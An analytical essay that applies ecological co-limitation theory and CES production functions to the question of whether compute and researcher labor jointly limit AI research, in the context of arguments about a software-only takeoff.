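# Can compute and researcher labor limit AI research progress at the same time?

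## The inputs to AI research and the argument for a software-only takeoff

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has two main inputs, compute and cognitive labor. Compute is computing power, supplied by the specialised chips that researchers use to train AI models and test ideas for better ones. Cognitive labor is the thinking, coding and judgment that go into the research. People supplied nearly all of this labor until about 2025, and AI systems now supply a large part.

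Suppose a leading laboratory gets ten times as many able researchers but no new chips, ten times as many chips but no new researchers, or ten times as many of both. Which of these changes would speed up its research, and by how much?

Nobody has tested how changing compute or labor affects a whole laboratory's progress, so direct estimates are guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) collected some in *Takeoff Forecast* while estimating how quickly AI could improve once it automates AI research. In an informal Twitter poll with 185 answers, the median respondent expected ten times the compute to speed up their research by a factor of between 1.2 and 2. Six AI safety researchers who answered a similar Slack poll gave a median factor of 1.18, and thought that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 60% of their present pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that frontier research depends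 more on compute than these people's work does, so they lower the 60% to 40%. They also guess that thirty times as many workers would make research about three times as fast in a laboratory where everyone already works thirty times faster than today.

These estimates rest on limited evidence, but in all of them the gain is far smaller than the increase in the input. The polls did not cover the case where both inputs grow together, which would be the most informative about how the two interact.

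### From an idea to an adopted improvement

For example, a researcher might think of a change to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, and judge it worth trying. A person or, now often, an AI system writes the code. The team finds bugs with a miniature run on a few chips, then does a small training run to see whether the change helps a model learn. They debate the result and, if it looks good, repeat the test at larger scale, because results from small models do not always carry over. The few changes that pass these tests go into the laboratory's next big training run.

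Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the labor in this cycle into experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results) and experiment implementation (coding, launching and monitoring the runs). The runs use chips. A single team therefore alternates between labor and chips, while the laboratory keeps its chips busy by running one team's experiment as another team writes code.

The main constraint shifts from labor to compute as a project moves from small experiments to large ones. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading AI companies discussed what slows their projects. They said that small experiments are limited mainly by the time it takes to code them. By the time a large one starts, most of the bugs are gone and the team is waiting for the run. One interviewee gave an example of why a laboratory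 can't rely on small experiments alone. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested only on small models could have rejected it.

### Three uses of compute

"More compute" can mean several things inside a laboratory. Researchers use experiment compute to test ideas. Other chips run the AI systems that work as programmers and researchers. The rest of the research compute goes into final training runs, which produce the models that the company releases. Serving customers requires additional compute. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on this in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion on compute for research and development.

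*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to final training runs. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, models that were never released, and what Epoch AI describes as "derisking runs", the trials that prepare for a final run.

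Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined that in a typical month, a laboratory uses most of its compute for the big training run. The spending figures suggest otherwise, at least over a whole year. But experiments leave chips idle more often than the big run does, between runs or after a crash, so they probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

The compute that runs AI workers is easy to overlook because these accounts do not list it separately. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume it takes 5% of a laboratory's total compute, which they project would run about 200,000 automated researchers in 2027. Hiring a person takes up none of a laboratory's chips, but AI workers run on chips that could be running experiments. With a fixed stock of hardware, adding AI workers therefore leaves less compute for experiments. This loss is small at 5%, but it would be large if a laboratory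 needed half its chips to run its AI workers.

In practice, the stock of hardware is growing fast. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Any speed-up in OpenAI's research this year therefore reflects both more labor and more chips, so it is weak evidence of what more labor could do alone.

### The takeoff argument and the compute objection

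Software progress is improvement in AI that comes from better methods rather than more hardware. It includes training algorithms that reach the same ability with less compute, better data, and cheaper additions such as prompting techniques or scaffolding (software around a model that lets it plan and use tools). Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, guessed in a September 2023 talk at Anthropic that software progress had driven about half of all AI progress over the previous five years.

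If methods matter that much, and AI systems can learn to find them, AI might improve faster and faster while the stock of hardware stays fixed. This is a software-only takeoff, which some writers call a software intelligence explosion.

1. AI systems become able to do all the cognitive labor of AI research, at least as well as the people who do it now.
2. The chips that trained such a system can run a great many copies of it, so cognitive labor multiplies with no new hardware.
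3. The extra labor speeds up software progress, even though the chips for experiments have not multiplied.
4. Better software makes the AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run, and the same chips now supply still more cognitive labor.
5. This added labor outpaces the rising difficulty of finding the next improvement, so each round comes faster than the last.

Sceptics who raise the compute objection dispute step 3. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out their case before arguing against it. The sceptics argue that machine learning is an empirical field in which nobody can work out in advance which ideas will succeed, so researchers need compute to test them. A laboratory can make better use of its chips only up to a point, after which having more AI researchers to code experiments makes no difference. The objection also applies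 to step 5, because if ideas get harder to find, each one may need more experiments than the last.

Davidson thought this the strongest objection to a takeoff, though not a decisive one. (Two others were that software improvements may run into steeply diminishing returns, which is a doubt about step 5, and that retraining a model from scratch to absorb new methods takes months, which would slow step 4.)

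One reply is that research needs chips only to run experiments. Forethought points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so software progress would itself loosen the compute constraint. This reply is weaker if researchers learn much only from experiments near the size of the newest models. Forethought doubts that such large experiments are necessary, partly because they have become scarcer over the past ten years without an evident slowdown in algorithmic progress.

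Another reply is that AI research may be a "strongest link" process, where progress can continue as long as one of several routes to better AI is open, rather than a "weakest link" process, where one stalled input stalls everything. Scaffolding might be such a route, since it needs few large experiments, but it is much less clear whether scaffolding alone would lead to enough progress.

The five researchers whom Forethought interviewed in March 2024 took a position between these camps. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times the cognitive labor. The researchers expected AI progress to go perhaps 2 to 20 times faster, and most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. The scenario favored fast progress, since compute kept growing at its usual rate and the copies ran on extra chips.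 The sample was also very small and recruited through the interviewers' own contacts.

### How much of the research AI does in late 2026

Step 1 has partly come true. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, and research staff believe they get several times as much done.

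People still choose most research directions. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains well behind them at choosing goals. In one test, Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when the human researcher had taken a detour, and asked its models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic chose each sample based on how well the human had done, so the figure for ordinary decisions presumably lies in between.

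Full automation was still a goal in the autumn. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies "closing the loop", which means having AI build its own successors, as the core business plan.

With partial automation, an experiment now takes very little human time to carry out, but it still takes compute. Some kinds of labor also remain scarce. As Claude produced more code, Anthropic's human reviewers became a new bottleneck. The company cites Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up limit the overall pace.

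### What makes an input limiting

An input is limiting if adding more of it, with everything else fixed, raises output even slightly. If ten times the compute made research only 20% faster, compute would still be limiting. Whether an input is limiting doesn't depend on whether it costs the most or whether people complain about it.

Compute and researcher labor can limit AI research progress at the same time, and how strongly each one limits it depends on how much of the other is available. Consider a hypothetical project in which a team spends four days coding and then three days waiting for its run. If coding were ten times faster, the cycle would shrink from seven days to 3.4, making it about twice as fast. If the run were ten times faster instead, the cycle would take 4.3 days, making it about 1.6 times as fast. Both changes together would make it ten times as fast. Labor and compute each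 limit this project, so it would be a mistake to call either one the bottleneck. Once coding is ten times faster, though, waiting takes up 3 of the remaining 3.4 days, so speeding up coding further would hardly help.

Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar estimate for a real company. If a team that normally gets 20% of the compute suddenly got all of it, the team would work perhaps 1.5 times as fast, because chips would sit idle while its members wrote code. Once AI makes coding nearly instant, they expect the same increase in compute to make the team about five times as fast.

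If a laboratory with many projects already has experiments ready to run and waiting for chips, faster coding only lengthens the queue. One researcher in Forethought's interviews described such a backlog. Labor might still limit progress in this case, because someone has to judge which experiments should run first and which should not run at all.

Remarks by laboratory leaders do not settle which picture fits. In *Leaked AI secrets at Anti Fund Summit* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen calls compute the bottleneck and says the company could use three times as much immediately and ten times as much in maybe two weeks. That does not show how much faster the research would go. OpenAI's research staff had grown only from a little over 300 to between 400 and 500 in a year, which might suggest that it had enough researchers, but Chen says the slow hiring was meant to keep bureaucracy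 down. In his view, managers should stop hiring well before a new recruit is "zero marginal add", and every recruit should add a great deal. If recruits do add that much, then able researchers were a limiting input at OpenAI too.

The answer also differs between kinds of research. In an older survey by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, AI researchers who used more compute were also more worried about lacking it, and the centre concluded that compute is not an "all-purpose lever" for AI progress. Answering the question for a given kind of research therefore requires finding out how output responds to more compute, to more researcher labor, and to more of both. Output might increase with only one of the inputs, with either, with one only after the other has been added, or only when both are added together.

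## How a four-arm experiment tells the kinds of limitation apart

Ecologists have names for these four outcomes and an experiment that can distinguish them. They developed both while studying which nutrients limit the growth of plants and algae. The traditional view was that only one nutrient can limit growth at a time.

### The law of the minimum

This answer is Liebig's law of the minimum, named after the nineteenth-century German chemist Justus von Liebig. It is usually illustrated with a barrel whose staves, of unequal length, stand for nutrients and whose water stands for the crop. The barrel holds water only up to the top of its shortest stave, so lengthening that stave lets it hold more, until another becomes the shortest. Lengthening any other stave has no effect.

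*On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants*, by van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham, reports that the agronomist Carl Sprengel had published the idea by 1828. In a discussion of salt as a fertilizer, Sprengel wrote that a plant that needs twelve substances will not grow if one is missing, and will grow poorly if one is scarce. In his 1855 version, Liebig wrote that a soil lacking one necessary nutrient is barren for every crop that needs it, that yields rise in proportion to the minerals in the manure, and that adding more of those minerals to a soil already rich in them does not raise the yield.

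Under the law, output equals the smallest amount of output that any one input could support if everything else were plentiful. For an AI laboratory with two inputs, this means output = min(people, chips), where "people" is the output that all researcher labor could support and "chips" is the output that compute could support. In its strictest form, the compute objection to a software-only takeoff is that this law holds and that chips support the smaller amount, or soon will.

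### Four arms and four patterns

A factorial experiment can test this law. An ecologist takes four similar plots of grassland, or four bottles of lake water, and adds nitrogen to one, phosphorus to another and both to a third, leaving the fourth untreated as a control. The ecologist later compares how much plant matter each contains. If the plants need more of both nutrients, adding only one won't increase growth, so without the arm that gets both, it would look as if neither nutrient was limiting.

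Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011), in *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*, sorted 641 such experiments with nitrogen and phosphorus. Their main categories were:

- **Single limitation:** one nutrient raises growth, and adding the other on top gives nothing more.
- **Serial limitation:** one nutrient raises growth by itself, and the other does so only once the first is there.
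- **Simultaneous co-limitation:** neither nutrient raises growth by itself, but the two together do.
- **Independent co-limitation:** each nutrient raises growth by itself.

They also had categories for experiments in which nothing changed and for those in which a nutrient reduced growth.

Harpole and colleagues do not count serial limitation as co-limitation. In a plot with serial limitation, nitrogen alone might limit growth at first, then phosphorus alone once nitrogen is plentiful. Only one nutrient limits growth at any moment, as in the barrel.

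Simultaneous co-limitation can also fit the barrel, since two staves may happen to be equally short, but independent co-limitation can't. If lengthening one stave raises the water, all the others must be longer, so lengthening one of those instead would do nothing. When adding nitrogen alone and adding phosphorus alone each clearly increase growth, the law of the minimum is therefore false for that plot as a whole. Likewise, if a laboratory's research sped up with more researchers alone and also with more chips alone, it would have no single bottleneck.

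Some ecologists use these names differently. When growth rises only after both nutrients are added, Harpole and colleagues call the limitation simultaneous, but *Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation* (Browning and Moore, 2023) calls it "independent co-limitation".

### Why a more-than-additive response is not enough

Some ecologists use a looser test and call two nutrients co-limiting whenever adding both increases growth by more than the sum of the increases from adding each alone. This test can indicate co-limitation where there is none, and can miss it where it exists.

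Suppose a control plot yields 100 kilograms. Nitrogen raises the yield to 150, phosphorus leaves it at 100, and both together raise it to 200. The combined gain of 100 is twice the sum of the separate gains, but phosphorus became limiting only once nitrogen was added, which is serial limitation. Now suppose that nitrogen raises the yield to 150, phosphorus to 140, and both together to 180. The combined gain of 80 is less than the sum of 90, but each nutrient limits growth from the start. The looser test, which checks only whether the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains, would wrongly count the first plot as limited by both nutrients at the start and miss the second.

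The answer also depends on the scale. If the yield starts at 100 kilograms, and each nutrient alone doubles it while both together quadruple it, the gains are 100, 100 and 300 kilograms, so the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate ones. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, the same gains are exactly additive. People usually describe AI progress in multiples, such as research going three times as fast, so a claim that labor and compute reinforce each other means little without a stated scale.

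### The decision rule

Harpole and colleagues therefore look at the response to each nutrient separately as well as at the interaction. They calculate three response ratios:

- ln(first alone / control)
- ln(second alone / control)
- ln(both / control)

A value of 0 means no change, and a value of about 0.7 means that growth doubled. They then calculate an interaction index from the original measurements, without logarithms:

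((both + control) − (first alone + second alone)) / control

The index is zero when the combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains, positive when it is larger, and negative when it is smaller. In the serial limitation example above, the index is ((200 + 100) − (150 + 100)) / 100 = 0.5.

The next step is to decide how large a response must be to count. Harpole and colleagues set the cutoff at 38.5% above the control, a response ratio of about 0.33, and applied the same proportion to the interaction index. They preferred a fixed cutoff to a significance test because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect, and a researcher who takes "not significant" to mean "no response" would then wrongly conclude that a nutrient doesn't matter.

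Harpole and colleagues derived the 38.5% cutoff from 124 of the experiments, whose reports included the variation between repeated plots. They classified these experiments with ordinary significance tests, then chose the cutoff that best reproduced the same labels. They acknowledge that any cutoff is arbitrary, and they reran the classification with cutoffs from 1% above the control to 32 times the control. The labels changed a good deal. Low cutoffs produced more independent co-limitation, because small gains from a single nutrient counted, while high cutoffs produced more simultaneous co-limitation and more experiments with no response.

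This matters for AI because many of the estimated effects are small. The median speed-up of 1.18 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's Slack poll would count as no response under the 38.5% rule, even though compute limits that work. The Twitter poll's range of 1.2 to 2 spans the cutoff.

The same project can also be classified differently depending on the size of the increase. In the earlier example of four days of coding and three days of waiting, the tenfold improvements show independent co-limitation, with an interaction index of 7.3. With only twofold improvements, the project speeds up by a factor of 1.4 from faster coding, 1.27 from faster runs and 2 from both. Faster coding now barely passes the cutoff, while faster runs and the interaction fall short of it, so an experimenter would conclude that only labor limits the project.

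### One production rule, several labels

The label can change even when the law of the minimum holds exactly and measurement is perfect. The table applies output = min(people, chips) to labs that differ only in how many chips they start with. Each lab starts with an output of 1, and the experimenter multiplies people, chips or both by the factor in the third column.

| People | Chips | Increase | Output with more people | Output with more chips | Output with both | Index | Label |
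|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2× | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Simultaneous co-limitation |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2× | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Serial limitation, people first |
| 1 | 3 | 2× | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Single limitation by people |
| 1 | 3 | 10× | 3 | 1 | 10 | 7 | Serial limitation, people first |

With 1 unit each of people and chips, the two are exactly balanced, so adding only one of them doesn't raise output. With 1.5 units of chips, doubling the people raises output only to 1.5, where chips become the limit. With 3 units of chips, the laboratory can double its people and still have chips to spare, so chips appear irrelevant. But if it multiplies its people by ten, output stops rising at 3, and the same laboratory moves from single to serial limitation.

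A takeoff would involve a very large increase in labor. Forethought's interviewers asked about 900 times as much cognitive labor. An experiment that only doubled the staff could easily miss a shortage of chips that would appear long before labor grew that much. The compute objection could therefore still hold even if the experiment found that more researchers help today.

The cutoff also makes the labels less reliable. A laboratory with 1.2 units of chips would have an output of 1.2 with more people, 1 with more chips and 2 with more of both. People are the only limiting input at the start, but the 20% gain from adding them is below the 38.5% cutoff, so the result would count as simultaneous co-limitation.

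For these reasons, *Are microbes colimited by multiple resources?* (Held and Manhart, 2024) warns that a four-arm experiment with one dose and one starting point is hard to interpret. It recommends measuring growth over a grid of nutrient concentrations, even if this leaves fewer repeats of each measurement. A four-arm experiment covers only four points on such a grid. *Bridging factorial and gradient concepts of resource co‐limitation* (Sperfeld, Raubenheimer and Wacker, 2015) develops a framework that connects the two methods.

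A full grid of starting points is expensive, but even a few are better than one. For *What drives growth responses of nitrogen and phosphorus (co-)limited primary producer communities?* (2024), ecologists grew algae for 21 days in water with 17.5, 35 or 70 times as much nitrogen as phosphorus, then ran all four arms at each ratio. An AI version would run the four arms in groups with few chips per researcher and in groups with many.

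### Three biochemical types

Saito, Goepfert and Ritt propose a second classification in *Some thoughts on the concept of colimitation*. They sort pairs of nutrients into three types based on what the nutrients do inside a cell. Their equations build on a standard formula for growth on one nutrient, in which the growth rate equals its maximum times S/(K + S). S is the nutrient's concentration, and K is the concentration at which growth reaches half its maximum.

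In type I, the two nutrients have unrelated functions, as nitrogen and phosphorus do. Saito and colleagues call this type "independent", using the word in another sense, to describe the nutrients' roles rather than the response to adding them. Two formulas could describe growth in this case. One multiplies the S/(K + S) terms for the two nutrients, so a shortage of either always slows growth. The other, Liebig's law, uses only the smaller term. A known objection to multiplying is that several slight shortages together reduce growth too much. Five nutrients that each allow 90% of maximum growth would together allow only 59%.

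In type II, one nutrient can substitute for the other. Many algae can use either zinc or cobalt in an enzyme that helps them take up carbon. If the two are perfect substitutes, growth depends on their combined supply, s = S₁/K₁ + S₂/K₂, and the cell grows at s/(1 + s) of its maximum rate. If both metals are very scarce and each contributes half of s, doubling either one raises growth by about 50%, and doubling both raises it by about 100%. The two metals are then independently co-limiting, but the interaction index is close to zero. Substitution is often only partial. The Antarctic alga *Phaeocystis antarctica*, for example, grows fastest with plenty of both metals, because each also has functions that the other can't perform.

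In type III, a cell needs one nutrient in order to acquire the other. Algae that lack zinc make less of the carbon enzyme, so they need more dissolved carbon in the water to grow at a given rate. In the equation for this case, K for carbon rises as zinc becomes scarcer. Adding zinc therefore helps algae that are short of carbon, even though the amount of carbon in the water is unchanged.

Saito and colleagues point out that the dispute over Liebig's law concerns only type I. In types II and III, both nutrients can clearly limit growth at once, as culture experiments have shown.

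Labor and compute in AI research seem to fit each type in part. Writing an experiment's code and running it are separate jobs, as in type I. But researchers can partly substitute labor for compute, as in type II, by thinking harder about which experiments to run and then running fewer. AI workers add a type III dependence, because a laboratory needs chips to run them. Asking which input is *the* bottleneck makes sense only to the extent that labor and compute are a type I pair.

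The three types also work best for a single species. *Community Interaction Co-limitation* describes them as incomplete for marine communities, where microbes supply one another with nutrients. A large laboratory may be more like a community than a single cell, because some teams build tools and data that others depend on.

### What changes when the plots are laboratories

These ecologists designed their tests for plants and microbes. Applying them to AI laboratories is an extrapolation, and some features of those laboratories would change how to run the experiment and interpret its result.

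One complication is that AI labor runs on compute. Browning and Moore note that a nutrient experiment assumes that only the intended nutrient changes, which is why oceanographers take great care to keep stray metals out of their bottles. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips breaks this assumption whenever it adds AI workers. Suppose the workers use 5% of the chips, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, and experiments use the rest. Doubling the workers would cut experiment compute by about 5%, but ten times as many workers would cut it by 47%. If research then slowed, the cause might be the lost experiment compute rather than a lack of use for the extra labor.

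The experimenter could give the new workers separate chips so that they don't take compute from experiments. This would test more cleanly whether labor is limiting, but it would no longer represent a software-only takeoff. Alternatively, better software could run more workers on the same chips, which would leave experiment compute untouched and match what the takeoff argument assumes. In the arm that gets only more chips, the laboratory would have to reserve the new chips for experiments. Otherwise, some of them would be used to run more workers, which would also increase labor.

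Laboratories also buy their own inputs, whereas an ecologist sets the dose of nitrogen for each plot. A company that suddenly had twice as many researchers might well order more chips for them, which would gradually turn its labor-only arm into the arm with both inputs. Freezing all purchases would prevent this, but the result would then apply only to the short run. Doubling a laboratory's chips and doubling its staff can also cost very different amounts, so a laboratory might get a larger response from doubling its chips and still gain more per dollar by hiring.

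Another difference is that discoveries accumulate. An oceanographer can fill a dozen bottles with the same seawater, but a laboratory can't return to its starting point after making a discovery. If it finds a training method that needs half the compute, its chips can do more, so its ratio of people to usable compute changes during the experiment. Discoveries also spread. If the treated group publishes a method or loses an employee to the control group, the control group speeds up too, and the measured effect shrinks.

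Finally, the experimenter has to decide whether to measure the pace of research or the total progress by the end. Held and Manhart distinguish growth rate from final yield in the same way, and compare them to a car's speed, which is limited by air intake or drag, and its range, which is limited by fuel. Most nutrient experiments outside the ocean measure yield. The takeoff argument is mainly about pace, which a single measurement at the end could miss. A laboratory could work twice as fast as the control group for a month and still end up in the same place if both exhausted the easy improvements. An experiment on AI research would therefore need to record progress at several points, with every group starting from the same model and code.

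## Why a system can end up limited by several inputs

Ecologists and economists have similar explanations for why more than one input can limit a system at once. More of one input may partly make up for a shortage of the other. A plant or a company may shift its effort or money until it has no surplus of anything. Or the system may consist of parts that lack different things, so that more of either input helps some of them. Which explanation is right matters for an AI laboratory, because they can imply similar effects from 10% more labor but very different effects from 100 times as much.

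### Partial substitution

Economists call the law of the minimum the Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief. *Inhibition of bacterial growth by antibiotics* (2025) uses it to model a bacterium's metabolism as a kind of assembly line. If each product needs fixed numbers of several parts, output depends on the number of complete sets, and extra parts of one kind don't increase it.

Most production is less rigid. A laboratory can use fewer chips by having its researchers think harder, or save researchers' time by running every variant of an experiment instead of working out which is the most promising. Microbes have some of this flexibility too. A cell can change the proportions of the nutrients it contains to suit the supply, and Held and Manhart list this "dynamic stoichiometry" among the possible causes of co-limitation.

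The CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") covers every degree of flexibility with one formula. With L for labor, C for compute and Y for research output, it is:

Y = (a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor counts relative to compute. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is easier to interpret. The formula assumes that σ is the same at every mix of inputs. L, C and Y all equal 1 at the laboratory's starting point, so L = 2 means twice its starting labor.

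| σ | ρ | The formula becomes | How well one input replaces the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | min(L, C) | Not at all (Leontief) |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1/(a/L + (1 − a)/C) | Poorly |
| 1 | 0 | L^a · C^(1 − a) | Moderately (Cobb-Douglas) |
| ∞ | 1 | a·L + (1 − a)·C | Perfectly |

The first and third rows are limiting cases, which the formula approaches as ρ goes to −∞ and 0, respectively. Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

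How strongly an input limits output at a given moment is a separate matter from σ. The usual measure is the output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1%. For labor in the CES function it is:

a·L^ρ / (a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·C^ρ)

The elasticities of labor and compute sum to 1 because doubling both inputs doubles output in this function. At the starting point, the elasticity of labor is a, so the elasticity of compute is 1 − a. Whenever σ is above 0, both elasticities are positive, so both inputs limit output, though one may do so very weakly.

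The earlier project takes four days of coding and three days of waiting. Its pace is 7/(4/L + 3/C), which is the CES function with σ = 0.5. The elasticities are 4/7 for labor and 3/7 for compute, which are the shares of the week that each step takes. Compute can substitute for labor here even though chips don't write the code. If coding slows from four days to five, the team can still finish in a week by using 1.5 times the compute to cut its run from three days to two. Any process whose steps can't overlap has this form.

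The elasticities change with the mix of inputs, and σ determines how. Suppose labor and compute each start with an elasticity of 0.5, and labor then grows tenfold. The elasticity of labor falls to 0.09 if σ is 0.5, stays at 0.5 if σ is 1, and rises to 0.76 if σ is 2. When σ is below 1, output also approaches a ceiling as labor grows and compute stays fixed.

Two answers about the same input are therefore enough to imply a value of σ. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's Slack poll, the median respondent expected to work 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of it. A Cobb-Douglas function can't fit both answers, because the gain implies a compute elasticity of 0.07 and the loss implies 0.22. A CES function with σ of about 0.63 and an initial compute elasticity of 0.12 fits both. Six people's guesses are no basis for estimating σ, but they match a common intuition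 that losing compute would hurt more than gaining it would help, which amounts to believing that σ is below 1.

Ecologists have arrived at the same formula. Held and Manhart describe a "generalized mean" model of yield:

y = ((s₁R₁)^q + (s₂R₂)^q)^(1/q), with q below 0

R₁ and R₂ are the amounts of two nutrients, and s₁R₁ and s₂R₂ are the yields that each could support if the other were plentiful. The model is the CES function with q in place of ρ and without the weights a and 1 − a. Leaving out the weights rescales the yield. If each nutrient could support 100 kilograms and q is −1, the model predicts 50 kilograms, whereas a CES function with equal weights would predict 100. The model also doesn't approach a Cobb-Douglas function as q approaches 0, because without the weights the predicted yield approaches 0 too. For a fixed q, though, the rescaling doesn't change σ or the output elasticities.

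The parameter q, which Held and Manhart write "tunes the degree of colimitation", corresponds to σ and not to an output elasticity. With q fixed at −1, two nutrients that could support equal yields have elasticities of 0.5 each, but if one could support nine times the yield of the other, the scarcer nutrient has an elasticity of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Held and Manhart recommend treating limitation as a quantity instead of a yes-or-no property. They don't commit to a formula, but the output elasticity is a natural one.

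For growth rate, as opposed to yield, they describe an "additive model":

g = g_max / (1 + K₁/R₁ + K₂/R₂)

Here K₁ and K₂ are constants that set how much of each nutrient the microbe needs. When both nutrients are very scarce, the 1 hardly matters, and the formula is approximately a CES function with σ = 0.5, like the project with coding and waiting.

Experiments on microbes provide stronger evidence against the law of the minimum than for any particular alternative. According to Held and Manhart, the few experiments that measured growth rates over a range of concentrations generally contradict the law. For example, *Independent Colimitation for Carbon Dioxide and Inorganic Phosphorus* found that most models with two limiting nutrients fitted one alga's growth better than a model with phosphorus alone. But co-limitation models make such similar predictions that noisy measurements rarely distinguish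 them, and *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum* (Tang and Riley, 2021) derived several of them as approximations of a single process. *Towards a more biologically realistic use of Droop's equations to model growth* (Cherif and Loreau, 2010) reports that the law of the minimum often fits better than models that multiply the effects of nutrients. This is compatible with the other findings because multiplying is only one of the alternatives. Estimates of σ for AI research will probably face similar problems, with far less data.

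### Adjustment

A cooper could make a barrel with uneven staves hold more by taking wood from the long staves and adding it to the short one. *Resource limitation in a competitive context determines complex plant responses* (Farrior, Tilman and colleagues, 2013) describes the corresponding argument about plants. If only one resource limits a plant, the plant is investing too much in capturing the others. A plant with plenty of light but too little water would do better with fewer leaves and more roots. According to the multiple limitation hypothesis, plants make such adjustments until every essential resource limits them equally. Bloom, Chapin and Mooney developed this idea in 1985 by explicitly comparing plants to firms.

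Cherif and Loreau apply similar reasoning to single cells. A cell can grow only as fast as its slowest nutrient uptake allows, so machinery that could take up other nutrients faster uses energy without speeding growth. Cells should therefore cut this spare capacity until all nutrients permit the same maximum growth rate. Cherif and Loreau offer evidence that they call circumstantial. Slow-growing cells often store more of a plentiful nutrient than they need, while most experiments near the maximum growth rate find no such excess.

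Evolution could produce the same balance. Held and Manhart reason that natural selection most strongly favors traits that relieve the most limiting resource. As that resource becomes less limiting, selection shifts to traits that relieve the next one, until all of them limit growth to a similar extent. In *Evolution of microbial growth dynamics*, Manhart concludes that selection should generally drive populations toward co-limitation.

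A laboratory's managers can reach a balance more directly, by moving money. Suppose the last dollar spent on chips adds three units of research output and the last dollar spent on researchers adds one. Moving a dollar from researchers to chips then adds two units at no extra cost. Each further move gains less, because chips become more plentiful relative to people. A laboratory that wants to produce its research at the lowest cost stops when a dollar adds the same amount either way. If w is the cost of a unit of labor and p the cost of a unit of compute, this happens when:

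(extra output from one more unit of labor)/w = (extra output from one more unit of compute)/p

Multiplying the top and bottom of each fraction by the amount of the input, and dividing both sides by total output, gives:

(elasticity of labor)/(spending on labor) = (elasticity of compute)/(spending on compute)

At the cheapest mix of compute and labor, each input's output elasticity is proportional to spending on it. A laboratory at this mix that spends three times as much on research compute as on researchers should have a compute elasticity three times its labor elasticity, for instance 0.75 and 0.25. An extra dollar spent on either input speeds up research equally, but a 1% increase in compute helps about three times as much as a 1% increase in labor. If the laboratory has a Cobb-Douglas function, doubling its compute makes research 1.68 times as fast, and doubling its labor makes it only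 1.19 times as fast.

If the law of the minimum holds exactly, a laboratory that adjusts its spending to minimize cost will buy compute and researcher labor in just the proportions it needs. The two inputs are then simultaneously co-limiting, meaning that progress speeds up only if both increase. For independent co-limitation, where more of either input helps by itself, the laboratory must also be able to substitute one input for the other to some extent, or have projects with different shortages.

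The cost rule also means that an economist could, in principle, infer σ from how laboratories respond to prices. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. A laboratory that minimizes its costs will raise its compute per researcher by 41% if σ is 0.5, 100% if σ is 1 and 300% if σ is 2. The share of its budget spent on compute falls in the first case, stays the same in the second and rises in the third.

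That inference depends on laboratories being able to buy what they want at the going price, which they can't do in a chip shortage. If the last dollar spent on chips still adds twice as much as the last dollar spent on people, the laboratory with three-to-one spending has elasticities of about 0.86 for compute and 0.14 for labor, a ratio of six to one. Anyone relying on its accounts would underestimate how strongly compute limits its research. Slow hiring creates the opposite error. If each recruit adds bureaucracy, as OpenAI's Mark Chen suggested, an outsider who counted only salaries would miss that burden and put the elasticity of labor too low.

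Balance also depends on how quickly a system can adjust its inputs. Farrior and colleagues note that a plant can have ample water in the morning, too little at midday and enough again by evening, and it can't rebuild its roots in between. Similarly, a company that gets a much better AI model may multiply its cognitive labor within weeks, while building new data centers takes far longer. Even if its inputs were perfectly balanced before such a jump, they may not be afterward.

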